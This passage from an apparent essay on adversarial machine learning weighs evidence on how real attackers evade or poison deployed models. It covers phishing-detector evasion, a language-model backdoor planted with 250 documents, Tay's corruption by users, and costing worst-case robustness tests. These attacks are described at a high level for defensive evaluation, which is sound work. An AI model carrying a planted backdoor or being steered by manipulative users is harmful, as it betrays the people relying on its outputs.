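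This measure can overstate how much data an attacker can alter, because an attacker can rarely alter all the public data that a company collects. It can also understate the risk, since the sabotaging labellers needed no public data. For language models, a percentage may also be the wrong measure, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents whatever the size of the training set.

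Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model without access to the company's data. The ML07 test, in which the tester fine-tunes a model with a known backdoor, is therefore relevant to more teams than a test that relabels a tenth of the training data.

### Phishing pages and gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and have little reason to calculate anything. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

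They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector identifies phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had fooled the detector with simple tricks that people have known for decades.

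The sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so experts would not have seen an adversarial example good enough to make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker produced it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, writing in their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)". The case study does show that attackers could get past a commercial detector without gradients, which is more useful for a tester to know.

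A 2021 contest provides similar evidence. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field. However, the winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting only queries, as most research does, would miss the extra time the winners may have spent.

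Attackers also face different conditions from those in the laboratory. On Facebook, a spammer's post has to get through four layers of defence, some of which use no machine learning. The first layers are partly meant to stop anyone sending the same thing thousands of times with small variations, and few posts reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The spammer doesn't learn immediately whether a post was blocked and may not know which layer caused the result. Testing only the last model is therefore a poor measure of how much spam gets through. By contrast, of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks and 89% considered only neural networks.

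*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, and describes blind changes to the traffic as a more practical attack. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this, so it is not a new observation.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

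Attackers have damaged deployed models. Mink and colleagues list three cases. Someone poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it labelled harmless files as malware. Attackers got past facial recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate victims. Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post abuse. Only the Ant Group attack was clearly a crime for money. The Twitter users corrupted Tay just by talking to it, and Kakkad and colleagues say this took less than 24 hours.

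More routine kinds of fraud also come up in interviews. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. One participant in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey had seen a black-box evasion attack in which users posted different comments to find out what set off a spam filter, then shared what they learned.

Mink and colleagues cite ten works in which researchers evaded production systems, six in which they extracted information from such systems, and two in which they poisoned them. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work on real products, but researchers have different motives from criminals and don't need to make a profit.

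Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of the one MITRE keeps for conventional attacks. MITRE now maintains such a catalogue, called ATLAS, and labels each case as an incident or an exercise. Tay and VirusTotal are among the incidents, while many of the evasion cases are exercises by researchers. A count of ATLAS cases meant to show how common an attack is should therefore leave out the exercises. Even then, the count can't be turned into a rate, because ATLAS, like OWASP's incident data for language models, doesn't record how many attacks failed.

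### The case for worst-case tests

Defenders of white-box testing can reply that the records miss many attacks. Attacks on models are hard to detect, and Mink and colleagues think the known cases may understate the true number. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says attacks happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise, but it takes the claim from another source. An attack could also go unnoticed in the bank's own records. If a thief alters a payment and the model accepts it, the bank eventually records a missed fraud that looks like any other.

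Under-reporting makes a low count less reassuring, but it can't show that the true number is high. A better reply is that an attacker could also find adversarial examples without gradients, only more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who never computes a gradient, and assumes that this attacker would search much as the researchers did, but by trying random changes and keeping the best. If a model has no adversarial examples within the budget, such an attacker will fail too.

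The reverse doesn't follow, because a white-box attack may find weaknesses that nobody would find in 300 tries. The bank should run both kinds of test and compare them. Suppose its detector catches 30% of frauds under a white-box attack and 70% under an attack limited to 300 accept-or-decline answers. The 40-point gap is the protection the bank gets from keeping the model secret and limiting queries. The bank would lose most of that protection if someone leaked the model file.

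An attack's frequency doesn't affect the result of a worst-case test, but it should affect what the bank does next. Kumar and colleagues describe risk as depending on an attack's impact and likelihood. Suppose a successful evasion campaign would cost the bank £2 million, and a defence that stopped it would cost £100,000 a year, including business lost from honest customers it turns away. The defence pays for itself only if the chance of such a campaign is above 5% a year. A robustness test can improve the estimate of the loss, but it doesn't measure that chance. The test can still be worth running when the defence isn't worth buying, because it costs far less.

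### Automation and the cost of an attack

The claim that attackers won't bother depends on what an attack costs, which can change. In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of cybercrime is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimising an adversarial example. Coding agents can now do a good deal of software engineering, so his estimate may already be out of date.

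Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours at £60 an hour to find a way past the bank's detector, and each extra payment that gets through earns the thieves £20. They would need 120 payments to recover the £2,400. If an agent did the same work for £50, they would need only three. Smaller gangs could then afford the attack, and the bank could no longer rely on the first trick failing before the thieves could pay for a second. Automation wouldn't make stolen cards free or reduce the risk of arrest, so the total cost would fall by a smaller proportion.

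The bank can measure the change by giving an agent a copy of the payment system, an attack library and the query limit that an outsider would face, then recording what the agent spends, including on failed runs, for each altered payment that gets through. Repeating this with each new generation of agents would show whether the attack is getting cheaper. The same agents could also connect a model to ART and run the attacks, which could help with the shortage of time and skills that Mink and colleagues found. Somebody would still have to check the agents' work, including the scaling in the wrapper.
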